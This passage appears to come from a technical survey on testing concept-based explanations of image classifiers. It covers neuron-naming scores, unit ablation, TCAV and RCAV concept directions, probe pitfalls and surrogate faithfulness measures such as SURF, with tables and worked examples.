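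Broden alone produced 185 names, but only 91 of the names in the combined run were not actions. So at least 94 concepts that the network had seemed to detect were no longer the best name for any unit. Altogether, 953 units changed their main name. One went from "bubbly", a texture, to "surfing", although its activations hadn't changed. There is no reason to think it would keep that name if the vocabulary were extended again.

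The name "surfing" does not show that the unit detects a movement, because Action Regions are boxes in single frames and the workers' checks favour actions that people can recognise without seeing any motion. A box around a surfer also contains the board and the spray, so a unit that responds to white water could match the box well. Two units in the same network both received the name "burning", but one responds to smoke and the other to flames. The network also associated crawling with babies, because babies did most of the crawling in its training clips.

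An evaluator could learn more by comparing the network with one trained only on photographs. If units in the photograph-trained network received nearly as many action names, the names would probably reflect objects and poses that any image classifier detects. Monfort and colleagues compare the four blocks of a single network and find units named after actions mainly in the last. This fits the idea that the network combines simpler features into actions, but units in the last block also respond to the largest and most complex patterns, whether or not these involve movement.

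### Does the name describe when the unit is active?

Researchers have proposed many scores for unit names besides IoU. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, show that almost all of them compare how active the unit is on each input with whether that input contains the named concept. They illustrate how the scores differ with a unit that responds to pets. They use six pictures, showing two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the unit is active on the dogs and the cat.

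| Name | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall here is the share of activating pictures that contain the concept, and precision is the share of pictures with the concept that activate the unit. For a unit that responds to pets, the label "animal" is too general but has the same recall as "pet", and the labels "dog" and "cat" are too specific but have perfect precision. Of the three measures, only IoU ranks "pet" above all the other labels.

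In the human check on Network Dissection, workers saw only the patches that activated each unit most. They could reject a name that didn't fit those patches, but they couldn't tell whether the unit ignored most other examples of the concept. Some of the 71% of names they accepted may therefore be too general.

Oikarinen and colleagues turn the example into two sanity checks for any score. In the missing labels test, they randomly delete half of the correct concept's positive labels. In the extra labels test, they randomly add positive labels until there are double the original number. The score should fall in both cases, and it passes if it does so for more than 90% of units, in trained networks and in simulations.

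Only five of the 18 scores passed: IoU, the F1-score, correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve. Most of the others failed because they handle rare concepts badly. If a concept appears in one image in a thousand, a unit's name can be wrong for all of those images and still be correct for 99.9% of the dataset.

Passing is a minimum requirement, so Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the scores on units whose correct names they knew, such as those in the output layer, where each unit stands for a class. They measured how well each score ranked correct unit-name pairs above incorrect ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives nearly 0. Correlation scored highest at 0.88, while IoU scored 0.81 and recall 0.67. IoU probably loses some accuracy because it reduces each activation to "on" or "off", and no single threshold suits every unit.

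Even with a good score, a small probe dataset can produce the wrong name. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derive limits on this error. For IoU calculated over whole images, with m candidate concepts and a confidence of 1 − δ, the measured value lies within

√( ln(2m/δ) / 2n )

of the true value for every concept. Here n counts only the images in which the unit is active or the concept is present. With 1,197 concepts, 95% confidence and 100 such images, the margin is 0.23. Reducing it to 0.04 would take nearly 3,400 images. These are worst-case figures and the usual error is smaller, but Broden has only 38 images per scene on average.

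Yan and colleagues also suggest a way to check how stable a unit's name is. The evaluator draws 100 new versions of the probe dataset by sampling its images with replacement, names the unit each time, and reports the most frequent names until they account for 95 of the 100 runs. In their tests, Network Dissection gave more stable names than CLIP-Dissect, which uses a model trained on images and captions to choose from a list of words and sometimes chose abstract ones such as "bibliographic". This check covers only the variation from resampling one dataset, and a different probe dataset may lead to different names. Yan and colleagues call the match between a unit's name and its activity "faithfulness", a narrower meaning than elsewhere in this literature because it leaves out whether the classifier uses the unit.

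### Testing names with generated images

Labelled datasets cannot test a name that nobody has labelled. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, get around this by giving the name to an image generator. They measure the unit's average activation on each generated picture and on ordinary photographs that serve as controls, and compare the two groups in two ways. The AUC is the share of pairs, one generated picture and one control, in which the generated picture activates the unit more, so 0.5 means no difference. The mean activation difference, or MAD, is

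(mean for generated pictures − mean for controls) / standard deviation for controls

Kopf and colleagues checked the method on output units from four ImageNet classifiers. The correct class names had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, compared with 0.44 to 0.49 for random names. They also used it to compare naming methods on the second-to-last layer of several networks. For a ResNet-50 trained on Places365, the average AUC was 0.94 for INVERT, 0.92 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.65 for MILAN. INVERT has an advantage because it chooses names by their AUC. MILAN produces free-form descriptions such as "white areas" or "nothing", and its low score may be partly because these are hard to draw.

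Telling a correct name from a random one is an easy test, however, and nearly right names are the more common problem. Both of CoSy's scores failed Oikarinen and colleagues' missing labels test: removing half the correct labels lowered the scores for only 53% and 60% of units in trained networks. The scores can miss this change because CoSy doesn't measure what else activates a unit. For example, every generated dog would activate the pet unit, so "dog" would score almost perfectly.

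Later results support this concern. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose a name for a unit, generates pictures of it, measures the unit's response and uses the model to propose a better name, repeating this ten times. One unit's name changed from "pool table" to "weightlifting". For 25% of units on average, the language model found a name that scored higher than any in the starting vocabulary, the 1,000 class names of ImageNet.

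LINE's names had an average AUC of 0.95 under CoSy. Zaigrajew and colleagues also measured the correlation between a unit's activity on real photographs and another model's score for how well each photograph matched the name. The average was only about 0.05. This was still the best result of the four methods they compared, and correlations are bound to be low when a concept is rare and the scoring model is imprecise. Even so, a name can score almost perfectly on CoSy and predict very little about the unit's activity on ordinary images. When LINE searched with a different image generator from CoSy's, its CoSy scores fell but the correlation stayed about the same.

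Each score misses something, so it makes sense to report several. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) reports the activation on generated images, the AUC and the correlation on real images.

Zaigrajew and colleagues also used an image editor to remove the named object from photographs, leaving the rest of the scene. Removing a volcano or a steam train reduced the matching unit's activation to almost nothing. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, which could also arise if the unit responded to something that usually appears with the object. The editor sometimes failed to remove the object or left traces of the edit, so a failed test doesn't always mean that the name is wrong.

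### Does the classifier use the unit?

None of these scores involves the classifier's output, so a unit could pass every test so far while the later layers ignored it.

To connect a unit to the network's output, Monfort and colleagues set a unit named "highway" to 1 and every other unit in its layer to 0. The highest-scoring actions were hitchhiking, towing, swerving, riding and driving. This shows which actions the unit is most strongly connected to, but not how much it contributes when 2,047 other units are active too.

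Removing a unit from a working network comes closer to answering the question. In their 2020 experiments, Bau and colleagues used a VGG-16 network trained on Places365, with 512 units in its last convolutional layer. They removed a unit by setting its output to zero, without retraining the network. They then measured how accurately the network could tell each scene from all others, a test on which guessing would give 50%.

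They first removed each unit separately to see how much it mattered for recognising ski resorts. The four units that mattered most were named "snow", "mountain", "house" and "tree". They then removed larger groups of units. To avoid choosing units that looked important by luck, they ranked the units on training images and measured the effects of removing them on other images.

| Units removed | Accuracy for ski resorts | Accuracy over all 365 scenes |
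|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | Not given |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing 20 of the network's 512 units left it barely able to recognise ski resorts, but it classified other scenes almost as well as before. It still recognised ski resorts, and very little else, when only those 20 units were kept. Across scenes, removing the 20 most important units for a scene reduced accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 percentage points.

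This is good evidence that the network depends on small groups of units for each scene. It is weaker evidence for the names, because Bau and colleagues chose the units by their importance and looked at the names afterwards. A unit that matched snow perfectly but had no effect on any scene would not have appeared among the top 20. They did find that, across the layer, units important for many scenes tended to match a concept more closely than units important for one or none, but this doesn't guarantee anything about a particular unit. The names are also less certain than in the original method, because the masks came from a segmentation network instead of annotators, and that network's average IoU on objects was only 23.4%.

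To test the names, one would remove units chosen by name and measure the effect. Bau and colleagues removed the 20 units that best matched trees from a network that generates pictures of churches. The area covered by trees in 10,000 generated pictures fell by 53.3%, while buildings stayed in place. For a classifier, one would remove the units that best match snow and check whether accuracy falls more for ski resorts than for scenes without snow. As a control, one would remove the same number of equally active units with other names.

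### The philosophical objection

Freiesleben argues that the evidence for concepts in single units is weak in terms of both activity and function. The argument about function draws on *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), which found that removing one unit hardly affects overall accuracy but significantly reduces accuracy on some classes. Freiesleben puts the average loss for a class at around 8%, with one extreme case of 50%. Freiesleben also expects that removing all 37 airplane units from the network mentioned earlier would make it only slightly worse at recognising airplanes.

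That expectation is a guess, and the ski resort results give some reason to doubt it. Removing a single unit can have little effect because other units respond to the same thing. Removing four units together lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points, and removing 20 lowered it by 28. These results fit a network that spreads a concept over several units, which is compatible with Freiesleben's main conclusion that single units don't represent concepts. They fit less well with the idea that named units have little to do with the output.

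The objection still holds in a narrower form. Removing the "snow" unit may make the network worse at recognising ski resorts because the unit responds to snow, or because it also responds to pale skies or steep slopes, and the drop in accuracy would be the same either way. An evaluator could test whether the unit's name describes its function by combining unit removal with the deletion tests used on images. Suppose that editing the snow out of ski resort photographs lowers the "ski resort" score by 0.40 in the intact network, but by only 0.10 once the "snow" unit is set to zero. Most of the effect of snow would then depend on that unit. If the drop stayed near 0.40, the effect would depend mostly on other units, however well the "snow" unit's name fitted.

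## Testing concept directions inside the network

A network may represent "snow" across several units, so a concept activation vector (CAV) gives every activation in a layer its own weight. These weights define a direction, and the evaluator must still check whether it represents snow and whether the classifier's output depends on it. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) treats the accuracy of the linear classifier behind the CAV as a measure of whether the network encodes a concept, and the TCAV score as a measure of whether the network uses it, but both measures can be misleading.

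### From labelled images to a TCAV score

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim and colleagues compute the score as follows:

1. Train the linear classifier on positive images, which show the concept, and negative images, usually random photographs. The CAV, v, is the vector at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the positive images.
2. For each image x of the class to be explained, calculate the directional derivative

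   S(x) = ∇h(a) · v

   where a is the layer's activations for x and h is the class score as a function of those activations.
3. Report the share of the class's images for which S(x) is above zero.

The derivative, S, is the rate at which the class score changes as the activations move along v. Suppose a layer has only two activations and v = (0.6, 0.8). If the gradient for one photograph is (2, −1), S is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, which is positive, so the photograph counts towards the TCAV score. If the gradient is (1, −1), S is −0.2 and the photograph doesn't count. Only the sign of S matters, so 0.004 counts as much as 0.4.

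Any two sets of images produce a direction, even two random sets. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times, with different random negatives. They then use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5, the value for a concept with no consistent effect.

In this invented example, an evaluator has 100 photographs of bedrooms and trains ten "bed" directions, using the same pictures of beds each time but new random negatives. Moving along one of these directions raises the "bedroom" score for 74 of the photographs, so its TCAV score is 0.74. The ten scores range from 0.69 to 0.81 and average 0.75, and the t-test easily rejects a mean of 0.5. For a stricter control, the evaluator shuffles the labels "bed" and "not bed" among the training images and trains 20 more directions.

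| TCAV score | "Bed" directions | Shuffled controls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.26 to 0.49 | 0 | 6 |
| 0.50 to 0.74 | 5 | 7 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 5 | 3 |

Seven of the 20 meaningless directions have scores at least as far from 0.5 as a typical "bed" direction. This comparison gives a p-value of 7/20, or 0.35, so the result for beds is unremarkable.

The two tests disagree because the ten "bed" directions share their positive images and so resemble one another. Their scores agree closely, which shows that the score is repeatable, but a meaningless direction can also have a repeatable score. The gradients for photographs of one class are often similar, so a random direction may raise the class score for most of them or lower it for most. If the part of the network above the layer is linear, the gradient is the same for every image, and almost every direction scores exactly 0 or 1.

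Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, measured how often this causes false alarms. They paired concepts with classes that seemed unrelated to them, testing colours for aprons and textures for great white sharks. TCAV with the t-test found a significant effect every time. Their own method, RCAV, takes a larger step along the direction and uses shuffled controls. It found a significant effect in 5% of tests for colours and 13% for textures, and in none after a correction for multiple testing. Either change alone still left many false alarms. For textures, before the correction, the rate was 60% for TCAV scores with shuffled controls and 93% for RCAV scores with the t-test. Some of these alarms may be real effects, since nobody knows for certain that the network ignores colour when it recognises aprons.

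Random negatives also make the score vary from run to run. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) proves that, under mild assumptions, the variance of a CAV falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random images. The TCAV score may not stabilize in the same way. If S is close to zero for many photographs, a tiny change in direction can switch them from "yes" to "no", and an evaluator might get 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. Averaging over several runs helps. Schnoor and colleagues instead replace the yes-or-no count with a smooth curve, on which a photograph with S near zero contributes about one half. They also question dividing the available images among many CAVs, because a single CAV trained on all of them is more precise. Either remedy makes the score steadier, but it must still be compared with scores for meaningless directions.

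### Does the direction represent the concept?

Researchers call the linear classifier in step 1 a probe, and often take its accuracy on new images as a sign that the CAV represents the concept. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, show that a probe can be fairly accurate without having learned the concept at all. They used a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet and 148 kinds of object from Broden, such as cars, dogs and buildings. For each object, they:

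1. trained an ordinary probe on 50 images with the object and 50 without;
2. ran this probe on more images without the object until it had wrongly accepted 50 of them;
3. trained a second probe, using these 50 false positives as if they showed the object and the original negatives as before;
4. tested both probes on 100 new images with the object and 100 without.

The second probe was trained without labelled examples of the object. For cars, its positive examples were images without cars that the ordinary probe had mistaken for images with cars, often because they showed roads and buildings. The second probes still averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the ordinary ones. Guessing would give 50%, so a probe can achieve 24 of the 31 percentage points above chance just from things that tend to accompany the object or look like it.

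The directions were also similar. The average cosine similarity between an ordinary probe and its false-positive counterpart was 0.62, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular directions. Ordinary probes for sinks and toilets, which often appear in the same room, had a similarity of only 0.44.

The similarity is harder to interpret than the accuracy. Both probes used the same negatives, and the ordinary probe selected the positives for the second, so the procedure itself makes them somewhat similar. Some of the false positives may also contain an object the annotators missed. These problems probably don't explain the whole result, because when Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues removed the false-positive component from the "car" direction, images generated to match the remaining direction showed much less road and vegetation.

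They propose three kinds of metric to replace ordinary accuracy:

- **Hard accuracy** is the probe's accuracy after the experimenter replaces the background of each test image with a random image that doesn't contain the concept.
- **The segmentation score** divides the probe's output into contributions from each location, and gives the share of the positive contributions that fall inside the object's mask.
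- **Augmentation robustness** measures how little the probe's output changes when the experimenter flips the image, removes its colour, adds noise or replaces the background. If Δa is the resulting change in activations and v has length 1, the score is 1 minus the average of |v · Δa| / ‖Δa‖.

They compared ordinary probes with several alternatives. The simplest is the difference between the average activations of the positive and negative images. A segmentation probe learns to predict which locations the object's mask covers, and a mixed probe averages an ordinary probe with a segmentation probe. Each type also has a pooled version, which sums each channel's activations over the whole image, so a feature has the same weight wherever it appears.

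| Probe | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.9% | 55.1% | 16.1% |
| Difference of averages | 80.4% | 53.5% | 14.3% |
| Segmentation | 63.3% | 59.0% | 23.1% |
| Mixed | 83.1% | 57.1% | 19.3% |
| Ordinary, pooled | 84.8% | 57.1% | 18.6% |
| Difference of averages, pooled | 82.3% | 53.9% | 15.5% |
| Segmentation, pooled | 72.8% | 60.7% | 22.5% |
| Mixed, pooled | 84.8% | 58.6% | 20.5% |

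Ordinary probes were barely better than guessing when objects appeared without their usual backgrounds. Part of this drop may be because objects pasted onto random scenes look unnatural. Segmentation probes had the highest hard accuracy and segmentation scores, but the segmentation scores are less impressive because these probes learned from the same kind of mask that the metric uses. Pooling improved hard accuracy for every type of probe. The mixed, pooled probe is a reasonable compromise if masks are available, but Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found no probe that fully matched its concept.

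The robustness scores are all high, from 0.91 to 0.99 when the background changes, but high scores alone are weak evidence that a direction represents a concept. In a space with 100,000 dimensions, roughly the size of the layer in this experiment, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so a random direction would score above 0.99.

Even flawed directions contained some information about the concept. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues calculated TCAV scores for "dog" on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. With every type of probe, dog breeds scored about 0.7 and most other classes scored close to 0.5. In several late layers, however, the scores for dog breeds did not stand out from those for other classes. Since probes usually become more accurate in later layers, choosing the layer with the most accurate probe may lead to a worse explanation.

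Choosing the training images more carefully can prevent some of these problems. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* recommends taking the positive and negative images from a single class. For "bed", this would mean using bedrooms with and without a visible bed, so that walls and curtains no longer separate the two sets, but bedrooms without a visible bed are rare. The direction for a concept can also differ greatly depending on whether the images come from ADE20K or Pascal.

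### Directions that read and directions that write

A probe that responds to beds and nothing else can still give a wrong TCAV score, because the best direction for detecting a concept is not always the direction in which the activations change when the concept is added. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, explain this by dividing a layer's activations into a signal and a distractor:

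a = αs + βd

Here α is the amount of the concept and s is the direction in which the network encodes it. The distractor, βd, is anything unrelated to the concept. To recover α from the activations, a reading direction w must satisfy w · s = 1 and w · d = 0.

Let s = (1, 0) stand for beds and d = (1, 1) for bright light. The reading direction is then w = (1, −1). A room with α = 3 and β = 2 has activations (5, 2), and w · a = 3, which is the correct amount of bed. But a step along w equals 2s − d, so it adds bed and removes light. Suppose a class score is the second activation, which depends only on light. Its derivative is 0 along s but −1 along w, so TCAV with the reading direction would wrongly indicate that beds lower the class score.

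An ordinary CAV is a reading direction because the probe learns the weights that best separate the two sets of images. This may help explain why TCAV gave colour the maximum score in Goyal and colleagues' experiment with coloured bars, even though colour had no effect on the classifier.

Pahde and colleagues estimated the writing direction as the difference between the average activations of positive and negative images, which they called a pattern-CAV. They compared it with the true direction, obtained from pairs of images with and without a concept. The concepts were timestamps on photographs of skin, increased brightness in hand X-rays and the body parts of FunnyBirds. In all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG16 network, pattern-CAVs were closer to the true direction, while ordinary CAVs separated positive from negative images better.

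Pahde and colleagues also ran TCAV on birds whose class depended on a single part. Pattern-CAVs gave the most extreme score possible for all three networks, while ordinary CAVs did so for only one. This evidence is weaker because they measured only the distance from 0.5, so a result suggesting that a bird's wings count against its own class would also have received the top score. They also used the last convolutional layer. The rest of the network after that layer may be close to linear, in which case even a poor direction can get an extreme score.

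Pattern-CAVs are the same as the difference of averages that had the lowest hard accuracy in *Probing the Probes*. The results are compatible, since hard accuracy measures how well a direction reads a concept, and pattern-CAVs are meant to show how the network writes it. The images also differ, because Pahde and colleagues inserted or varied the concepts in these tests, whereas ordinary photographs of beds also contain pillows, walls and lamps. The difference of averages includes everything that differs between the images with beds and those without, so it is a good estimate of the writing direction for beds only if beds are the main difference.

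### Moving the activations

TCAV measures the effect of an infinitely small step along a direction. RCAV, the method of Pfau and colleagues, takes a step of a definite size t and measures the change in the probability of the class:

s(x) = p(a + t v/‖v‖) − p(a)

The score for a class is the share of its images for which this change is zero or positive, minus 0.5. It runs from −0.5 to 0.5, with 0 meaning no consistent effect. The evaluator repeats the calculation with directions trained on shuffled labels. The p-value is the share of these directions whose scores are at least as far from zero as the original score.

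Pfau and colleagues checked RCAV against changes to real images. They increased the contrast of cancerous tissue in images of lymph nodes so that a network trained to recognise cancer would rely on contrast. They then changed the contrast of test images by 3% and recorded how much each output changed. RCAV correctly predicted which of two images would have the larger change in output in 83% to 92% of pairs, depending on the layer, compared with 45% to 70% for TCAV. On pictures of clothing with artificial textures, the figures were 64% for RCAV and 53% for TCAV. The comparison is a little unfair to TCAV, which was designed to describe whole classes.

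RCAV's weaker result on clothing shows a limit of any method based on a single direction. Changing the texture moved the activations in different directions for different pictures, so in most layers no CAV could represent the change well. If the step along the CAV is too long, it may also produce activations that no image would produce, just as covering part of an image with grey produces an image unlike any in the training data.

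Pfau and colleagues used the probe's weights as the direction for the step. Those weights are a direction for reading the concept, which can differ from the direction for writing it, so an estimate of the writing direction is a better choice.

### Learning both directions together

*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025) presents a method for learning a reading and a writing direction for each concept without labels. The method sorts the activations of image patches into groups and learns a detector for each group. The detector's weights are the reading direction. The method estimates the writing direction from how the activations vary with the detector's output, using only patches in which the detector finds the concept.

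The version tested for influence also pushes each reading direction towards a right angle with the writing directions of other concepts. To connect the directions to the classifier, it shifts the activations to a point where every detector is undecided, then adjusts the directions until the classifier is undecided there too.

The first test used artificial activations in eight dimensions, built from three concepts and two distractors with known directions. Each image had two patches with one concept each, and each pair of concepts defined a class. A small network learned the three classes with 96.33% accuracy. The method found all three concepts, with an IoU of 1.0 for each detector, and the writing directions matched the true ones almost perfectly. Without the right-angle constraint, the detectors still found the right patches but measured the amount of each concept less accurately (an error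 of 0.31 instead of 0.06), and the writing directions were worse. This shows that the method works when activations are sums of concepts and distractors, as it assumes, but activations in a trained network may not be.

They then applied it to the last convolutional layer of five trained networks, three of which are shown in the table. Precision is the share of a detector's selected patches that contain the concept it is named after. PCA is a standard method for finding the directions in which the activations vary most. The last two rows give the number of writing directions that significantly affected at least one class under RCAV.

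| | ResNet18, Places365 | EfficientNet, ImageNet | ResNet50, Moments in Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions learned | 448 | 1,120 | 1,792 |
| Average precision of detectors | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Same, for PCA | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Average IoU of detectors | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Directions with a significant effect | 304 | 673 | 1,353 |
| Same, without the two extra features | 291 | 93 | 370 |

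On Moments in Time, about three quarters of the directions significantly affected at least one action, compared with about a fifth without the two extra features. The improvement was also large on ImageNet but small on Places365. Because the comparison changes both features at once, it doesn't show how much each contributes.

A direction can have a large effect on the output without having a clear meaning. On Moments in Time, PCA's directions rarely matched a concept, yet the average strength of their effect was 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.84 for the learned directions. Doumanoglou and colleagues suggest that directions that mix several concepts may influence more classes. Another possible reason is that little of the network lies above the last convolutional layer, so nearly any direction has a consistent effect. The number of significant directions is more informative,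 because RCAV compares each direction with meaningless controls.

Nobody knows the true directions in these networks, so Doumanoglou and colleagues checked whether the detector and writing direction in each pair matched. They repeatedly altered an image to strengthen a detector's response and tracked how the activations moved. For the networks trained on Places365 and ImageNet, about 90% of the writing directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with this movement. This supports the pairing, but the altered images look unnatural, and the activations may move differently when a real object appears.

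An experiment with a planted watermark gives clearer evidence that reading and writing directions differ. Doumanoglou and colleagues trained a small network to recognise three chess pieces, with the word "rook" printed on half of the training images of rooks. The network was 93% accurate on clean images, but it classified every piece as a rook once the watermark was added, which reduced its accuracy to 34%. One of the learned detectors found the watermark with an IoU of 0.85. Subtracting its writing direction wherever it found the watermark raised accuracy to 65%, still far below 93%, and lowered accuracy on clean images by only one percentage point. Subtracting the reading direction, which is given by the detector's weights, brought no improvement, and neither did subtracting nine of ten random directions.

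### What the names leave uncertain

Because the method uses no labels, Doumanoglou and colleagues named the directions afterwards with Network Dissection. In a run with 512 directions on the Places365 network, 407 received names, but some shared a name, so there were only 269 distinct names. Combining the detectors that shared a name raised their average recall from 0.20 to 0.35, so directions with the same name often respond to different examples of the concept. A result for one direction named "grass" may therefore not hold for another with that name.

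Some directions raised the score of a class with no obvious connection to their names. Doumanoglou and colleagues give three possible reasons: the network may use the concept, the effect may be tiny (since RCAV records only its sign), or the name may be misleading. The first reason is plausible for the Moments in Time network, which classifies only 28.4% of clips correctly and may well have learned odd associations. RCAV cannot identify a misleading name, because it tests the direction without using the name. The risk of misleading names is considerable for this network, whose detectors have an average IoU of 0.06, barely above the 0.04 that Network Dissection requires for a name.

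## Checking whether the concepts reproduce the model's output

RCAV can show that a "grass" direction raises a class's score, but not how much of the score comes from grass. Some methods explain a prediction with a set of concepts and a weight for each one. If such an explanation is faithful, an evaluator should be able to calculate the classifier's output from the concepts and weights alone.

### Surrogates and completeness

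A surrogate is a function that turns an explanation back into an output. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja (2025) define an explanation as more faithful when the average difference between the surrogate's output and the classifier's is smaller. Measured faithfulness therefore depends on the surrogate as well as the explanation.

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed an early test of this kind, the completeness score:

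completeness = (accuracy from concepts − chance) / (classifier's accuracy − chance)

The evaluator measures the accuracy from concepts by mapping the concept values back to the layer's activations, with the best mapping available, and running the rest of the network. A score of 1 means that the concepts are enough to match the classifier's accuracy. The score can expose gaps that tests of single concepts miss. Suppose a classifier's prediction depends on whether the number of features present is odd or even. An explanation that leaves out one feature has a completeness of 0, even though every feature it lists affects the prediction.

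*Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) suggests calculating the score for concepts that users have labelled. If the score is low, users can label more concepts.

The weakness is in the mapping. Yeh and colleagues use a small neural network, a two-layer perceptron with 500 hidden units. It can combine the values for "bed" and "lamp" in complicated ways that a person reading the explanation never sees, so a high score may be due to the perceptron. *ConceptSMILE* (2026) uses another powerful surrogate, XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, to predict how confidence in a concept changes when parts of an image change. A good fit shows that the trees can reproduce this behaviour, but there are too many of them for a person to follow.

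Completeness also compares the surrogate's predictions with the correct labels rather than the classifier's own predictions, so a surrogate that corrected some of the classifier's mistakes would score higher.

In *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) introduce ICE, a method that doesn't use the perceptron. ICE writes a layer's activations as a sum of a few concept directions, each in a non-negative amount, plus a residual. To test it, they drop the residual, run the remaining layers on the concept sum, and report how often the predicted class stays the same and how much the correct class's score changes. The test doesn't use the importance weights that ICE shows to users, so those weights could all be wrong without affecting the result.

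### SURF

Kumar and Ahuja want a surrogate that is as simple as possible, uses every part of the explanation, and comes with an error that covers every class. Their measure, SURF (short for "surrogate faithfulness"), copies the form of a classifier's final layer. Leaving out a constant, that layer gives class i the raw score, or logit,

y_i = h · f_i = ‖f_i‖ (h · v_i)

where h is the vector of activations, f_i is the class's weight vector and v_i is the same vector scaled to length 1. In effect, the layer measures how far the image lies along one direction per class and multiplies the result by an importance, ‖f_i‖. SURF replaces these with the explanation's own concepts and importances:

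ŷ_i = Σ_k α_{i,k} c_{i,k}

Here c_{i,k} is the value of the class's k-th concept in the image and α_{i,k} is its importance. Nothing needs training.

SURF reports two errors, both averaged over the test images. The logit error is the average of |y_i − ŷ_i| over all classes. The probability error is

½ Σ_i |p_i − p̂_i|

where p_i and p̂_i are the probabilities that the two sets of logits produce. It runs from 0 to 1 and equals the share of probability that would have to move from one class to another to make the two outputs match. Kumar and Ahuja report both because logits have different scales in different networks, while probabilities can hide errors in the classes that the classifier rules out.

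The following numbers are invented, for one photograph and a classifier with three classes:

| Class | Concepts (value × importance) | Rebuilt logit | True logit | Rebuilt probability | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedroom | Bed 2.0 × 1.2, pillow 1.0 × 0.6 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.844 | 0.574 |
| Hotel room | Headboard 1.0 × 0.7, towels 0.5 × 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.114 | 0.348 |
| Office | Desk 0 × 1.5, monitor 0 × 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.042 | 0.078 |

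The logit error is (1.0 + 0.5 + 0)/3, or 0.5. The probability error is (0.270 + 0.234 + 0.036)/2, or 0.27. The surrogate and the classifier both choose "bedroom", so comparing only their top answers would reveal no error. But the classifier came fairly close to choosing "hotel room", which the explanation does not show.

### A control with random concepts

To check the measures themselves, Kumar and Ahuja made three explanations whose order of faithfulness they knew. The perfect one uses the final layer's own directions and importances. The second keeps the directions but has random importances, and in the third both are random. The classifier was a ResNet-50 trained to recognise the 101 kinds of object in Caltech-101. Each cell shows how often the surrogate's top class matched the classifier's (top-1 agreement), followed by the probability error:

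| Explanation | SURF | ICE's test | Completeness perceptron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100%, 0.000 | 100%, 0.000 | 9.0%, 0.865 |
| Random importances | 97.5%, 0.862 | 100%, 0.000 | 9.0%, 0.865 |
| Fully random | 1.3%, 0.883 | 3.3%, 0.882 | 97.6%, 0.125 |

As expected, ICE's test did not detect the random importances. The perceptron's agreement was far higher with random concepts than with perfect ones, rising from 9.0% to 97.6%. Its logit error also rose, from 1.97 to 168.2, which did indicate a problem, but completeness doesn't take logits into account.

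This result is a little unfair to Yeh and colleagues. A perceptron of this size could have represented the right answer for the perfect explanation, so the 9.0% probably reflects failed training. When Kumar and Ahuja trained it with a different objective, agreement was about 6% for all three explanations. Kumar and Ahuja also gave the perceptron only one concept value per class, whereas Yeh and colleagues' perceptron takes all the concepts as input at once. The control still shows that a learned surrogate's score can depend more on how its training went than on the explanation.

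The perfect explanation has exactly the form that SURF assumes, so its error must be zero, which makes SURF's success less impressive. The row with random importances is more informative, because top-1 agreement was still 97.5% even though the probability error was almost as high as for a fully random explanation.

### Seven methods compared

Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven methods that discover concepts without labels, allowing about five concepts per output. CDISCO, ICE and CRAFT factorise the activations of each class's images in different ways. ConceptSHAP optimises its concepts for completeness. MCD represents each concept by several directions instead of one, and HU-MCD combines this with a model that cuts images into segments. The last method is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that expresses activations as a sum of a few directions from a large shared set.

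The tasks were recognising objects in Caltech-101, predicting yes-or-no attributes of faces in CelebA, and estimating a person's age from a photograph, with a different network for each.

| Method | Caltech-101: top-1 agreement | Caltech-101: probability error | Caltech-101: logit error | CelebA: attribute accuracy | Age: error in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 0.2% | 0.932 | 3.40 | 50.7% | 32.6 |
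| ConceptSHAP | 6.3% | 0.882 | 3.28 | 51.0% | – |
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 0.878 | 3.19 | 19.6% | – |
| ICE | 98.9% | 0.628 | 3.33 | 76.1% | – |
| MCD | 99.4% | 0.426 | 2.60 | 96.6% | – |
| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 0.384 | 1.97 | – | – |
| Sparse autoencoder | 99.2% | 0.195 | 1.04 | 81.9% | 3.67 |

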